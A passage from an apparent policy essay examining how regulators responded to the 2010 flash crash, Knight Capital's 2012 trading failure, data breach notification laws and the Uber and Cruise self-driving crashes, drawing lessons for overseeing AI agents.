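The causes of the flash crash remained in dispute for years. The futures exchange doubted that one order could have had such a large effect, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with misleading other traders that day by placing huge E-Mini orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The dispute fits Birkland's observation that a disaster can multiply explanations, but it did little to delay price limits, which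 work the same way whoever started the fall.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's failure to SMARS, software that split a customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders for different trading venues.

Knight had written new code for SMARS so that customers could use a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on August 1, 2012. To switch on the new code, Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was complete, and it never retested Power Peg after the change.

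From July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and the firm had no procedure requiring a colleague to check. On August 1, between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Once trading began, seven servers worked properly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal that the parent order was complete. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares short (without owning them).

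Senior staff could see the positions growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could stop orders. Its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

Knight had missed an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC concluded that it had "reacted to the events narrowly". This was brief retrenchment within a single company, even though the loss gave Knight strong reason to look further.

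The exchanges rescued some traders in 2010 by cancelling their trades, but after the flash crash they adopted stricter rules about which trades they would cancel. Under those rules, they cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, too few to rescue the firm. Knight survived on emergency money from investors and merged with a competitor, GETCO, in July 2013. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty that October, less than 3 percent of what the failure had already cost.

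### The price limits

The two failures and a run of breakdowns at the exchanges themselves led to six main reforms.

| Reform | Who has to act | Proposed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock circuit breakers | Exchanges | May 2010 | Began in June 2010; limit up-limit down replaced them |
| Limit up-limit down | Exchanges | April 2011 | Approved as a pilot in 2012, permanent in 2019, extended in 2026 |
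| Market Access Rule | Brokers | January 2010 | Adopted in November 2010 and still in force |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Exchanges and brokers | May 2010 | Complete in July 2024, then cut back |
| Regulation SCI | Exchanges and clearing houses | March 2013 | Adopted in November 2014; the SEC dropped a wider version in 2025 |
| Regulation AT | Futures traders and exchanges | November 2015 | The CFTC withdrew it in 2020 |

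The SEC approved single-stock circuit breakers about five weeks after the flash crash. If a large company's share price moved 10 percent within five minutes, every exchange paused trading in the stock for five minutes. The pause could start only after a bad trade had happened, so one typing error could halt trading in a healthy stock.

Limit up-limit down blocks the bad trade instead. For each stock, the system keeps calculating two prices:

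lower limit = R × (1 − p)  and  upper limit = R × (1 + p)

R is roughly the average price over the last five minutes, and p is 5 percent for the most heavily traded shares and 10 percent for most others. A share in the first group that has averaged $40 can therefore trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes. The SEC said in 2019 that the pauses allow for real changes in value, while the limits deal with mistaken trades and brief shortages of buyers.

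The limits have become slightly stricter over time. When the exchanges asked the SEC in 2018 to make the pilot permanent, they also proposed to stop doubling the permitted price range in the first fifteen minutes of the trading day. In 2026 some exchanges were preparing to trade through the night, and FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading* describes their plan to limit prices between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. as well. They cited the flash crash, sixteen years earlier, as a reason. The SEC published the plan for comment on June 4, received no comments and approved it.

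The exchanges and the SEC's economists studied data from the pilot, and the SEC reported in a notice that the limits had dampened price swings. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to recalibrate them. These favourable findings warrant some caution because they come from the organisations that run or approved the system. On August 24, 2015, a steep fall at the opening set off nearly 1,300 pauses in a day. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, and the pauses made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. The exchanges then changed how they reopen a paused stock. In June 2024 a fault in the central feed that distributes the limits, on which every exchange relies, let Berkshire Hathaway shares trade about 99 percent below their real price. The New York Stock Exchange later cancelled the trades.

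Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market from a 10 percent drop to 7 percent, which triggered four halts in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. The price limits have outlasted several changes of administration, so they count as durable reform.

Price limits would not have saved Knight, though. In 37 of the 154 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. In most of the others, it traded enormous quantities at fairly ordinary prices, which would not trigger a price limit.

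### The duties on firms

The Market Access Rule was meant to catch that kind of error. The SEC proposed it in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it six months after it. The rule requires a broker to have automatic controls that check orders before they reach the market and reject any that are mistaken or duplicated, or that would take the firm past a set capital limit. The broker must also describe the controls in writing and review them, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

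The rule had applied to Knight for about a year when the firm failed. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm complied. They had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Their written description left out one important trading desk until July 2012, and the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" for complying. The SEC judged that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event.

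The penalty against Knight was the SEC's first under the rule. The agency later fined larger firms, including Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch. In 2012 the rule was in force but little used, and it probably took a public failure at a well-known broker to make other brokers read it carefully.

Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) replaced a voluntary programme with binding duties. Exchanges, clearing houses and the largest private trading venues must test their systems, keep backups and report serious faults to the SEC. It doesn't cover ordinary brokers, so it would not have applied to SMARS. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025, after a change of administration.

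The CFTC adopted weaker rules for automated trading than it first proposed. Its 2015 proposal, Regulation AT, would have made many futures traders register, test their algorithms, and keep their source code where the CFTC or the Justice Department could inspect it without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly because they regard that code as their most valuable secret. A revised version in 2016 covered fewer firms and required the CFTC to approve each request for code. In 2020 the agency withdrew the whole proposal and adopted three general principles that make exchanges, rather than the firms that write the algorithms, responsible for preventing and managing disruptions caused by electronic trading.

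### The audit trail

Investigators of the flash crash had to combine records from separate markets. On May 26, 2010, twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a rule requiring a single database of every order in American shares and options. It adopted the rule in July 2012 and left the exchanges to design, build and run the database. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the agency approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and they reported that the system was complete on July 15, 2024, fourteen years after the proposal.

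In 2016 the SEC estimated that the Consolidated Audit Trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the exchanges' initial 2025 budget was over $248 million. Much of the increase came from data volume, since the plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year and the system took in 154 trillion in 2024. The budget was less than five times the estimate for more than ten times the planned data, which is a better result than the complaints suggest. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* adds that the system had cost over $500 million to build and that a federal appeals court struck down its funding arrangement.

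The SEC then began to scale back the system. According to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Relaxes CAT Requirements*, in 2025 it let the exchanges delete some data and relaxed the next-day requirements for linking each order to the trades that followed. It also removed investors' names, addresses and years of birth, after years of complaints about privacy. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the head of the American Securities Association had called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The system's budget for 2026 fell to about $156 million.

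In November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule and take over the database, using money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would still have to report substantially the same trades. The agency's chairman, Paul Atkins, had written in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (2026) that the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027. The audit trail has survived in a reduced form, perhaps partly because regulators gave up the alternative. FINRA, the brokers' own regulator, retired its older audit trail in 2021, and no other source now shows individual orders across all the markets. Dependence on Congress for money is a new weakness, because Congress could fund the database as thinly as it funded the Disaster Mitigation Act.

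### Why the narrow rules lasted

The price limits came quickly and stayed, while the wider duties came late, were narrowed or were dropped. This is partly because the exchanges wanted the limits. An exchange that paused a falling stock alone would send the trading to its competitors, so each needed a rule that bound them all, and they already had the computers to apply it. The limits hardly affect a trading firm on an ordinary day, whereas registering, testing and handing over source code would cost it money every day and might expose its methods.

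The pilot also helped. By the time the SEC had to decide whether to keep limit up-limit down, the exchanges had years of measurements, which the defenders of Project Impact had lacked, and a standing committee to adjust the details.

The audit trail still drew more opposition than the price limits in 2026. Atkins counted hundreds of comments on the audit trail that year, while the overnight price limits drew none. Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) describes the SEC's proposal, made one week after it published the overnight plan, to abolish a core trading rule about two decades old that stops an exchange from trading at a worse price than another exchange displays. A general respect for old rules therefore does not explain why the price limits survived.

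The Market Access Rule has lasted even though it places a broad duty on firms. It had two advantages over Regulation AT. The SEC had the proposal ready before the flash crash, and the rule applied to brokers, whom the agency already licensed and inspected. Many of the firms that Regulation AT would have covered had never registered with the CFTC, so they resemble AI developers more closely than brokers do.

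### What a circuit breaker for AI agents would need

The circuit breaker for shares took only five weeks to introduce, which makes a similar one for AI agents attractive. But the exchanges could move that fast because they already had a central venue, comparable time records and the authority to cancel trades.

Orders for American shares pass through a small number of regulated venues, and for each share one listing exchange can declare a pause that the others must obey, while AI agents act on websites, email accounts and company databases that have no common operator. The nearest thing to a central venue is the developer's servers, where the developer can cut off a model's access. It can't do that once a customer has downloaded the model and runs it elsewhere. The 2026 proposals for powers to shut down AI models, and for an industry standards body modelled on those in finance, would create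 some of the missing authority but would not create a central venue.

Markets also have prices, so a computer can detect a problem by checking one number. An agent asked to tidy up a customer database produces no such number. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and no firm-wide limit that would stop orders automatically. As a partial substitute for a price check, an agent's owner could similarly cap the money it spends, the files it deletes or the outside systems it contacts. These caps would resemble the Market Access Rule more than limit up-limit down, and the owner could apply them without waiting for a central venue. They would not stop an agent from doing serious harm with a single permitted action.

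Without a common clock, nobody can establish which program acted first. The SEC's 2026 proposal would require firms to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time and check them throughout the trading day, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Synchronizing computers is now easy, but investigators also need to connect an agent's actions at several companies to one original instruction, as the audit trail connects child orders to their parent, and this is harder. Building those links took the exchanges fourteen years, even with a single regulator and much simpler events to record.

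The exchanges could cancel trades because their members had accepted the rules in advance, and because in 2010 buyers and sellers had three days before they had to exchange money and shares. Some agent actions can also be reversed. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment. But nobody can recall a copied medical record, so pausing after an action like that is useless, and the agent's owner would have to block or delay the action itself. The exchanges drew roughly this lesson when they replaced single-stock circuit breakers.

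Someone also has to know when and how to stop the system. Knight's engineers made things worse by removing code that worked, and the SEC found that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Halting trading in a share leaves its owners' holdings unchanged, but halting an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave the records split between two systems. Its operator would need a tested way to undo or finish the job before relying on a stop button.

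## Data breaches: many incidents, a duty to notify, little else

Data breaches have exposed Americans' personal information, such as card and Social Security numbers, for more than twenty years. Industry counts recorded 1,579 breaches in 2017 alone. No single breach changed the law as quickly as the elixir deaths or the flash crash did. All fifty states now require organisations to notify people whose data has been exposed, but the law does much less to make them protect it.

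### California's law and ChoicePoint

California enacted the first notification law in September 2002, and it took effect on July 1, 2003. A business or state agency that holds Californians' personal data must promptly tell them if an unauthorised person has probably obtained it in unencrypted form. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the bill, was new to the legislature and wanted a bill that was likely to pass. He later attributed its passage to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures" and several other accidents (quoted in Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*).

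No other state followed until 2005. That February the data broker ChoicePoint, which compiled and sold personal records, wrote to about 35,000 Californians, as California's law required, to say that identity thieves might have their information. The thieves had also obtained records on people in other states, who at first heard nothing. After wide press coverage and demands from 38 state attorneys general, ChoicePoint agreed to notify everyone, and InformationWeek reported that the company would send 110,000 more letters. The final count was 163,000 people.

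Legislators in other states could now easily argue for a notification law, since their own voters had learned of the theft only because of California's law. Twenty-two states enacted notification laws that year, according to Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015), and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2005) observed that most of them followed California's text. Romanosky and colleagues connect this to a much older finding that American state legislators avoid untried laws but struggle to resist even weak demands for a law once enough other states have adopted it. Half the states for which the dates are known took four months or less from filing a bill to signing it. By the end of 2009, 45 states had a law in force, and the last two states without one, Alabama and South Dakota, enacted theirs in 2018.

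The ChoicePoint theft fits Birkland's idea of a focusing event, but it became one because an earlier law required notification. Without that law, the public might never have heard of the theft. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also might not have been able to reach its own settlement with ChoicePoint, as the privacy training company TeachPrivacy pointed out at the time.

Congress also considered legislation, and *Data Security* (Stevens, 2006) lists about ten bills that were pending at once. Data brokers favoured a narrow bill that would override state laws. It required notice only where there was "a significant risk of identity theft", and apparently let the company that had lost the data judge that risk. None of the bills became a general notification law, though federal rules do cover health records and financial firms. Their failure probably helped the state laws survive, because a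 weak federal standard could have overridden the stricter ones.

### Equifax

Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, keeps records on how people borrow and repay. In March 2017 it received a warning about a critical flaw in software it used to handle consumers' queries. Its security team ordered staff to fix every affected system within 48 hours, but according to the FTC (2019), nobody checked that they had. Knight Capital had made much the same mistake with its eighth server. Attackers got in through the flaw and found administrators' passwords stored as plain text, which they used to move around the network for months. They took at least 147 million names and dates of birth and 145.5 million Social Security numbers. Equifax noticed suspicious traffic in July and told the public in September.

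The Equifax breach made an unusually strong case for reform. It affected nearly half the population, most of whom had never chosen to deal with Equifax, and a House committee later called it "entirely preventable". Congress held several hearings. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said it was "long past time" for federal security standards, and a national notification law also looked likely. But the bills "petered out", according to Axios' *After Equifax's mega-breach, nothing changed* (2018). One of them, from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner, would have required annual inspections of the credit bureaus and fined them for breaches. The consumer group PIRG, in *Consumers should protect themselves with credit freezes*, estimated the fine for a breach like this one at $1.5 billion or more.

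Congress did create a right to free credit freezes in May 2018. A freeze stops lenders from seeing a person's credit report, so a thief cannot easily open an account in that person's name. Several states already required free freezes. Like the drug safety powers of 2007, the measure passed as part of a bill that an industry wanted, in this case one that loosened banking rules. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center summed up the first year after the breach as "free security freezes and not much else" in WABE's *1 Year After Equifax Data Breach, Not Enough Has Changed*.

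States did somewhat more. Eight state banking regulators made Equifax agree to improve its security and submit to audits. Alabama, Colorado and Nebraska passed data security laws, and Consumer Reports counted a dozen or so states that already required businesses to take reasonable care of data. California passed a broad privacy act.

In July 2019, Equifax agreed to pay between $575 million and $700 million to settle with federal agencies and the states, its main penalty for the breach. The upper figure is less than $5 per person affected and less than the company's revenue for a single quarter of 2018. The chief executive, Richard Smith, and several other executives had resigned by then (Sell and Sweet, 2019, *Equifax to pay up to $700M in data breach settlement*). The security news site Decipher noted that the share price was up a year after the breach.

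One part of the settlement resembles durable reform, though it binds only Equifax. The company must run a security programme, have an outside assessor examine it every two years, and have its board certify the company's compliance every year. The assessor must test samples and interview employees, so the check goes further than the certificate Knight's chief executive signed.

### Colonial Pipeline and the unfinished federal rule

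In May 2021 criminals broke into the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and demanded a ransom. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers queued for petrol. Even people who ignore letters about stolen passwords could see this failure. The Transportation Security Administration already had authority over pipelines, and within three months it ordered operators to report attacks and adopt specific protections.

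For other industries, Congress chose to require reporting through the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which became law in March 2022, ten months after the Colonial Pipeline attack. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to that attack, to the earlier SolarWinds hack of government agencies, and to fears of Russian attacks after the invasion of Ukraine. Operators of essential services will have to report a serious incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

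Companies do not have to report yet because the act left the details to a CISA rule that is not yet final. The agency published a draft in April 2024, and many of the comments asked it to cover fewer companies and require less of them. In August 2025 it postponed the final version to May 2026, past the legal deadline, and it later postponed it again to September. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule reached the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The statute is in force, but more than five years after the pipeline closed, its main duty has not taken effect.

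### Did notification reduce identity theft?

The state laws are old enough to test, and their staggered dates help. Romanosky and colleagues collected the identity theft complaints that people in each state made to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, in half-year periods, which gave them 800 observations. Their model was, in simplified form,

log(T) = βL + controls + state effect + period effect

where T is the number of complaints in a state and period, and L is 1 if the state's law was in force and 0 if it was not. The state effect absorbs whatever makes one state permanently different from another, and the period effect absorbs anything that changed across the whole country at once. The controls include income, unemployment and other fraud complaints. What remains, β, compares the change in states that had just adopted a law with the change in those that had not.

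The published version puts the reduction at 6.1 percent. An earlier version put it at 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8. Romanosky and colleagues also checked whether states with more identity theft had adopted laws sooner, which would have made cause and effect hard to separate, and found no sign that they had. The laws could not have reduced identity theft much, because surveys at the time traced at most about a third of it to companies' data, and breach notices don't prevent identity theft that starts in other ways, such as with a stolen wallet.

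Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used two decades of complaints to compare each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier complaints had followed a similar path. The basic duty to notify consumers reduced complaints by about 3 to 5 percent. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced them by about 10 percent, as did extending the duty to encrypted data. Laws that made companies announce even low-risk breaches were followed by about 5 percent more complaints.

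The result for regulators makes sense because a state attorney general can investigate and sue, while a customer who gets a letter can freeze a credit report. In 2018, states jointly obtained $148 million from Uber over a breach it had hidden. The result is also relevant to AI incident reporting, where who receives the report may matter more than the deadline.

Fatigue may explain the increase after low-risk notices. Critics warned early on that people who received too many letters would stop reading them. In one FTC survey, 44 percent of identity theft victims had ignored a breach notice, and fewer than 10 percent of the people ChoicePoint wrote to accepted its offer of free credit monitoring. But those figures date from 2008 or before, and the ChoicePoint letter was probably the first that most of its recipients had received, so their response looks more like indifference from the start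 than fatigue. Romanosky and colleagues thought the laws' effect might have worn off, because they could detect it a year after adoption but not at eighteen months. Their two estimates, 3.1 and 2.4 percent, are too close to show a decline. Kesari's result may also have arisen because letters prompt people to report thefts they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

### Did companies spend more on security?

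Legislators also hoped that embarrassment would make companies more careful. That depends on customers or investors punishing a breach, and most of the evidence suggests that they hardly do. One study cited by Romanosky and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 0.6 percent on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, and soon recovered. Another, cited by Kesari, also found a small, brief drop. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach it disclosed in 2007, and a year later its quarterly profit was up 47 percent.

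Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked at customers directly. In September 2014 the hardware chain Home Depot admitted that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers. Hydari and colleagues used 20 weeks of one bank's debit card records to compare 188 Home Depot stores that had a store of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not. They reasoned that angry customers could easily leave if there was a Lowe's nearby and would mostly stay if there was not, but they saw no difference between the two groups after the news.

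They conclude that the threat of lost revenue, and perhaps the laws that rely on it, may be empty. Their sales figures are too noisy to strongly support this, since the margin of error includes a fall of about 15 percent. The number of visits is better evidence and makes a fall of much more than 5 percent unlikely.

Companies did respond a little. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, tracked 213,810 companies using Internet Archive records of the software versions their web servers reported. California's law led companies based there to run server software that was 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer than it would otherwise have been, or about a week or two. On the busiest websites, the software was about a month newer. Updating servers is only one part of security, though, and companies may have put their effort into other parts. Miller and Tucker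 (2011, cited in Murciano-Goroff) found that hospitals encrypted more data in states with notification laws. Those laws often excuse a company from sending notices if the lost data was encrypted, which gave hospitals a clear reason to encrypt it.

Researchers disagree about whether breaches became rarer after notification laws passed. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports significantly fewer breaches, more technology specialists among executives, and more repairs to weak controls. Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler found no reduction in breaches. The data may not settle the question, because the laws reveal breaches that companies would once have kept quiet, so the count can rise even while security improves.

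### Why disclosure was easier to require than security

A notification law costs a company almost nothing until it has a breach, while a security law costs every company money every year. A security law also needs standards that define what counts as secure and inspectors to check compliance, neither of which a notification law requires. Regulation AT ran into the same difficulty with trading firms. Companies also had less reason to fight a notification rule that forty other states already applied to them. The duty depends on where the customer lives, not where the company is based, so a national retailer had to send notices in most of the country whether or not one more state passed a law.

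Victims were poorly placed to ask for more. Stolen data may go unused for months or years, and 56 percent of identity theft victims in an FTC survey did not know how the thief had got their details. Someone whose data has leaked from five companies cannot tell which leak caused the loss. Banks and shops also absorb most of the loss. In 2005 thieves took an average of $6,383 per victim, but the victim's own share was $422. Millions of people therefore have a small grievance and do not know whom to blame, unlike the parents of children injured by thalidomide, who had a serious grievance and knew which drug was responsible.

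About fifteen states have security laws, so the contrast between the two kinds of law is not absolute. A federal rule also required financial companies to protect customers' data, and the FTC accused Equifax of breaking it. But a duty to take reasonable care is vague, and regulators often test it only after a breach, when disclosure supplies the evidence.

### Insurers, boards and lawsuits

The best argument that notification achieved more than the modest averages suggest is that a company announcing a breach also alerts its board, its insurer and lawyers who might sue it. Equifax's chief executive lost his job because of the announcement, and the company planned to raise its spending on security and technology by $200 million the following year. Neither seems likely to have happened if Equifax had been free to fix the flaw and say nothing.

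Insurance can either encourage companies to improve their security or reduce their reason to do so. An insurer that expects to pay for notification letters, lawyers and credit monitoring has reason to ask about passwords and software updates before it sells a policy. But *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could* (Vaaler, 2023) lists insurance among the reasons the laws may fail, because a company can accept the risk and pay a premium instead of improving its defences. Which effect is stronger depends on how closely insurers check, which the studies of notification laws do not measure.

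Lawsuits have a similar weakness. Kesari cites research showing that a company is more likely to be sued when customers have lost money, and less likely when it has offered them free credit monitoring, so an inexpensive offer can help it avoid a large claim. Courts are also reluctant to compensate people for worry alone. California's privacy act, passed the year after the Equifax breach and in effect since 2020, partly addresses this. If a company's poor security leads to a breach, Californians can claim between $100 and $750 each without having to trace a loss to the breach. A breach affecting a million Californians could therefore lead to claims of at least $100 million.

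## Self-driving cars: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

A self-driving car is closer to an AI agent than a trading program is, because it has to interpret its surroundings before it acts and may interpret them wrongly. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Both companies later left the business. Congress still has not passed a self-driving car safety law, but federal officials have ordered companies to report crashes, and California can revoke their permits.

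### What Uber's software detected

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, when the car approached at about 45 miles per hour. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

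| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
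| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would slow the car gently and sound an alert. Uber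 had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

A short calculation shows how much the confusion cost. A car travelling at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

to stop. At 44.6 miles per hour (19.9 metres per second) and the software's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, that is about 28 metres. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, which adds about 13 metres. When the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, the car was a little under 50 metres away and could still have stopped. At 1.2 seconds it had about 22 metres left, too few even for immediate full braking, though braking would have made the impact slower.

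The operator was supposed to make up for these limits. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, so it knew that people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

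### Arizona's suspension and Uber's exit

Uber stopped testing on all public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test a week later, eight days after the crash. Arizona had courted Uber, which moved its cars there in December 2016 after it refused to apply for a Californian testing permit and California revoked the cars' registrations. Arizona's requirements were much looser. The NTSB criticised the state for having no safety review of applications when the crash happened and for not creating one in the following twenty months. The city of Tempe did replace a brick path on the median, which could encourage people to cross there, with rocks.

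Uber resumed testing on December 20, 2018, nine months after Herzberg's death, with two people in each car and a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away. It had removed the one-second delay, turned Volvo's emergency braking back on and created a separate safety department. Uber's own simulation indicated the new software would have prevented the crash. These changes went well beyond a pause, but they applied to very little driving. In late 2019 the company was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 miles per hour.

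In December 2020 Uber handed the unit to Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. It did so partly because of the crash, but also because the unit was expensive and the pandemic had badly hurt Uber's taxi business. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

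The crash frightened the public for a while. In surveys by AAA, the American motoring association, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in spring 2018, and was 61 percent in early 2025.

### What Cruise told regulators

On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the car's software classified this as a side impact instead of a frontal one, so it drove the car forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

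Cruise met regulators the next day. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that some employees already knew about the dragging and had not told the colleagues who were to explain the accident. Those colleagues learned of it while watching the video with the officials. Cruise said it had tried to show the full 45-second recording, but Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that "internet connectivity issues" cut it short. Nobody from Cruise told the officials what the full recording showed. The company also did not correct its first account to the press and the public, which blamed the other driver and omitted the dragging.

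California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses companies to carry passengers, also suspended Cruise's permission. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff.

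Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) reports the firm's most favourable finding. The other findings were harsh, and Welch's *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (2024) describes executives who had treated regulators as adversaries. The favourable finding looks weaker since Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

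### Why concealment cost more than the crash

The three main government penalties were all for what Cruise had said or left out. The utilities commission fined it $112,500 for withholding information. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, obtained a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's crash reports had omitted the dragging. After its admission to prosecutors, Cruise paid another $500,000 and entered a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets the government revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms. The penalties total about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise.

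The loss of trust was much more expensive. In August 2023 the utilities commission had allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. The company lost its main market within three months and never resumed driverless rides. On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. Cruise was losing billions of dollars a year before the collision, so GM might have stopped funding it eventually anyway. But fourteen months without driverless revenue, while a competitor expanded, made the spending much harder to justify.

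Uber's case is roughly comparable. Its car killed someone, and its software and supervision were more clearly at fault than Cruise's were for the first impact, yet it gave the NTSB comprehensive data and was testing again within nine months. That same year, it paid the states a large settlement over the data breach it had hidden. The comparison is limited because Uber was testing without passengers, while Cruise was already running a commercial service under closer scrutiny. The DMV also learned of the dragging and of Cruise's incomplete account together, so it is unclear from the suspension alone which weighed more. Still, if Cruise had described the dragging on October 3, it could have argued about a software fault. By October 24 it also had to persuade officials to trust its safety data, which regulators need when they cannot inspect every decision a car makes.

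AI developers have the same advantage over officials because they hold the logs. Those who have disclosed agent failures late in 2026 have taken a similar risk. But Cruise needed permits to operate, and California could withdraw them without going to court first. AI developers generally don't need an equivalent permit.

### The order to report crashes

NHTSA could penalise Cruise for its crash reports because of an order it issued on June 29, 2021, more than three years after Herzberg's death. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) records that the agency served the order on 108 companies. These companies had to report serious crashes within 24 hours and other crashes involving self-driving systems once a month. The order also covers driver-assistance systems, in which a person remains responsible for driving. Crashes involving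 Tesla's driver-assistance system were a large part of the reason NHTSA issued the order.

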